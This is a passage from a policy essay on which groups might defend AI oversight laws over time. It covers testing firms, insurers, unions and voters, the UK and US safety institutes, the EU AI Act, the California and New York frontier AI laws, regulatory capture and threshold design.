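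A law that required outside testing of AI models would probably create a similar industry. Testing firms would have good reason to defend the requirement, but much less reason to defend a regulator that checked whether their tests were any good.

### The pilots who defended an aviation rule

Aviation is a clearer case of success. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, Congress required first officers on airlines to have the same certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. First officers had previously needed about 250 hours.

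In 2023 regional airlines, which were short of pilots, backed proposals to let more simulator training count toward the total. The main pilots' union and the families of people who died in the crash campaigned against them, and Congress kept the rule when it renewed the aviation agency's powers in 2024. The families had moral authority and the union had members, money and staff. The union's members also had an economic interest, because a rule that makes pilots scarce tends to raise their pay.

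That interest helped the rule last, but a counter-constituency may defend an ineffective rule as firmly as an effective one. The value of this rule is disputed. Both pilots of the Colgan flight had flown more than 1,500 hours. Supporters argue that the certificate also requires better training, while critics think pilots build up hours in small planes without learning much about airliners.

### Who might defend AI oversight

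Six groups are plausible candidates.

| Group | Size | Stake in oversight | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and audit firms | Small, unless accounting firms enter the market | Large if the law requires testing | Weak among AI evaluators, strong among accountants |
| Insurers | Large | Small unless developers have to buy insurance | Strong |
| Companies that already comply | A few | Moderate, since rivals could save money after a repeal | Strong |
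| AI company staff | Thousands | Mixed | Informal |
| Unions | Millions of members | Mainly jobs and working conditions | Strong but divided |
| Worried voters | Large majorities in some surveys | Small for each person | Very weak |

Testing firms have the most direct stake, but today they are few, and developers mostly choose whether to give them access. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system that could enlarge this group. Government would license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause with their models. Both groups would have reason to defend the system, since if it were repealed, certifiers would lose business and developers would lose their legal protection. But the protection that wins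 developers' support would harm the public, because some victims could no longer sue the developer.

Insurers could matter as much as testers if they had large sums at risk. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer takes the institute's ratings into account. Some insurers have instead sought permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. An insurer that doesn't cover a risk has little reason to defend rules that reduce it, so lawmakers would probably have to require developers to carry insurance first.

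Companies that comply with safety rules could help defend them, since they already have lobbyists and money. Anthropic, for example, endorsed California's frontier AI law and has backed a campaign network that favors stronger safeguards. But its interests could change if investors pressed it to release models faster, and a company that supports a mild law may still fight a strict one.

AI developers have few staff, but find them hard to replace. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their expertise makes them a valuable audience for a regulator that needs a reputation for competence. However, many also own shares in their employers, and signing a letter takes less commitment than campaigning for years.

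Hollywood's writers' and actors' unions won limits on AI in their contracts after striking in 2023. Those limits protect jobs and performers' likenesses, but a union has no obvious reason to spend money defending tests of whether AI could help someone make biological weapons. Building trades unions also want more data centers. A law that combined safety testing with protection for workers might attract union support, but it would be longer and give opponents more to attack.

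Worried voters are the largest group of potential defenders. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. The preference ran in the same direction in every country, though it was not statistically significant in China. Ideology made no difference, which is encouraging for durability because, as Patashnik notes, laws passed by one party alone are more likely to face repeal.

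The survey also suggests two weaknesses in public support for safety. Well-educated people with high incomes and professional jobs, who tend to have more political influence, favored safety less strongly than others. People who expected AI to affect them personally cared more about safety, so support may depend on how threatening AI seems at the time. Opponents of data centers are much better organized, but most of them want to stop construction and have no particular interest in model testing.

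### What has survived so far

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 under a Conservative government. Labour won power in 2024 and kept the institute, but shelved the Edinburgh supercomputer. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it toward crime and national security, leaving out bias and free speech. Its budget is about £66 million a year, but no law guarantees its existence. Burnham's use of the institute's warnings suggests that it has gained what Carpenter would call an audience in the prime minister's office.

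The American institute started with about $10 million, far less than its British counterpart. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. It kept the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It also took on evaluating foreign models and resisting foreign rules that burden American companies. In both countries, the work that survived was useful to security officials.

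The US government went further in vetting AI models than its earlier rhetoric suggested. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes such vetting, complained in July that under a White House order on frontier AI, models had been "evaluated, withheld from the market, and re-released" without anyone knowing the standard. Officials' alarm about what the models could do is a likelier cause of this change than a constituency for testing, since none had grown large enough to explain it. The change is also easy to reverse, because a president can withdraw an order as easily as issue one.

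The EU AI Act shows how vulnerable a rule is before companies have to follow it. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Its main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due a year later. Executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until as late as December 2027, but left most of the duties for general-purpose models in place. Patashnik's argument would predict this, though the Commission also had other reasons to delay the high-risk duties, since their technical standards were late and they affect many more companies.

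California's experience suggests that a law may survive partly because it requires little. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and commissioned experts to advise on a new approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended public reporting, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluation. The law Newsom signed in September 2025 included the first two but did not require outside audits, so it creates almost no business for testing firms. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law that December after negotiating changes that made it more like California's. The New York law takes effect in January 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will last.

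Both laws also have to survive federal attempts to override them. The House version of the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, as did child safety groups and musicians. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects singers from AI imitations of their voices, abandoned a compromise she had negotiated. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

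That vote is the best evidence so far that AI rules can win defenders. But most of those defenders cared about children, artists or the powers of their states. Laws on frontier models benefited because the same provision threatened them too. A proposal that overrode only frontier AI laws might not face the same coalition. President Trump has also tried other routes, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

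### Voluntary promises and Amodei's proposal

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if rivals continued, arguing that pausing alone would not make the world safer. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. No outsider could enforce the promise, and no one's job or legal rights depended on it. Customers and investors, the outsiders with the most influence over Anthropic, had more to gain from new models than from a pause.

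Amodei's November 2026 proposal would replace such promises with law. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices, and the government could block dangerous training. Because the rules would also bind Anthropic's American rivals, they would address its objection to pausing alone. They would create a larger counter-constituency than California's law does by supporting a profession of evaluators and making companies invest in testing. The power to block training would probably have the fewest defenders, because testers are paid whether or not the government uses it and every developer has reason to fear it.

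### Capture and safety language

A counter-constituency that earns its living from AI companies may end up serving those companies' interests. Auditors face this risk because the companies they examine choose and pay them. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. Evaluators inside labs could come to identify with the people they work beside, as bank supervisors have. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks.

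Governments can reduce this risk by having an independent body assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry. They can also rotate evaluators, as the US nuclear regulator does by limiting how long its inspectors stay at one plant. The PCAOB shows the limits of independent funding. Its money comes mostly from fees on listed companies, but the SEC still approves its budget and appoints its members.

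Companies could also influence a regulator by supplying most of its information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups did. This is reassuring about public comments, but companies can also lobby in private meetings or fund research. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's warning that a rule one group likes isn't necessarily the product of capture. A better test is whether the regulator ever imposes costly measures that the industry opposed.

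Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge raised a different objection in 2025, arguing that companies can use technical claims about safety to steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor them. A developer might choose its own tests, publish impressive results and then say that no law is needed. On this view, a growing safety profession could help companies avoid regulation. The objection is strong when companies decide what to measure and whether to publish it, but weaker when a law lets outsiders choose the tests and requires a company to act on a bad result. Voluntary testing can still help prepare for such a law, because a government can't require tests that nobody knows how to run.

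### Whether oversight protects large companies

Large companies can bear fixed costs more easily than small ones. The $90 million testing rule would be a minor expense for a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year but could ruin one with $50 million. Established developers might therefore support oversight to keep out competitors, and that support would make the oversight last, though for a bad reason.

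California tries to avoid this by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ FLOP. But as Ball points out, the frontier keeps moving, so a fixed computing threshold that covers only the leaders today may cover many smaller developers in a few years. A revenue threshold holds up better over time, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

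### Keeping rules open to revision

If oversight gains strong defenders, they may also protect rules that have stopped making sense. AI changes fast enough to make this likely. Ball notes that many thresholds written before 2025 missed reasoning models, which gain much of their ability in a later stage of training than those thresholds measured. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early choices can shape policy for a long time, and recommend that governments be able to change both what a threshold measures and where it is set.

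Drug approval is a poor template for the same reason. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI*, doubt that a simple version of it would suit frontier AI. A drug stays the same after approval, while developers may update a model almost every week.

| Design | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Forces legislators to reconsider the rule | Opponents can end it by blocking renewal |
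| Scheduled review | Brings in new evidence while the rule stays in force | Legislators may ignore the findings |
| Thresholds set by an agency | Can change quickly | A hostile agency can exempt most companies |
| Duties on companies, not models | Survive changes in how developers train AI | May miss dangerous models from small developers |
| Competing certifiers | Allow several methods at once | Developers may choose the most lenient |

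An expiry date is risky for AI oversight because the oversight's supporters may still be weak when that date arrives. Scheduled reviews are safer. Under California's law, for example, a state department recommends each year whether to update the law's definitions, but they stay in force until the legislature changes them. Competing certifiers would need a regulator able to remove the lenient ones, and that regulator would also need defenders.

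Agencies can adjust thresholds faster than legislatures can, but the SEC's attestation proposal shows how they can use that power to shrink a rule. A legislature could let the agency replace outdated measures of which companies count as frontier developers on its own, but require a vote before it exempts more than, say, a tenth of the companies covered, so that any large cut in the rule's coverage would have to be made in public.
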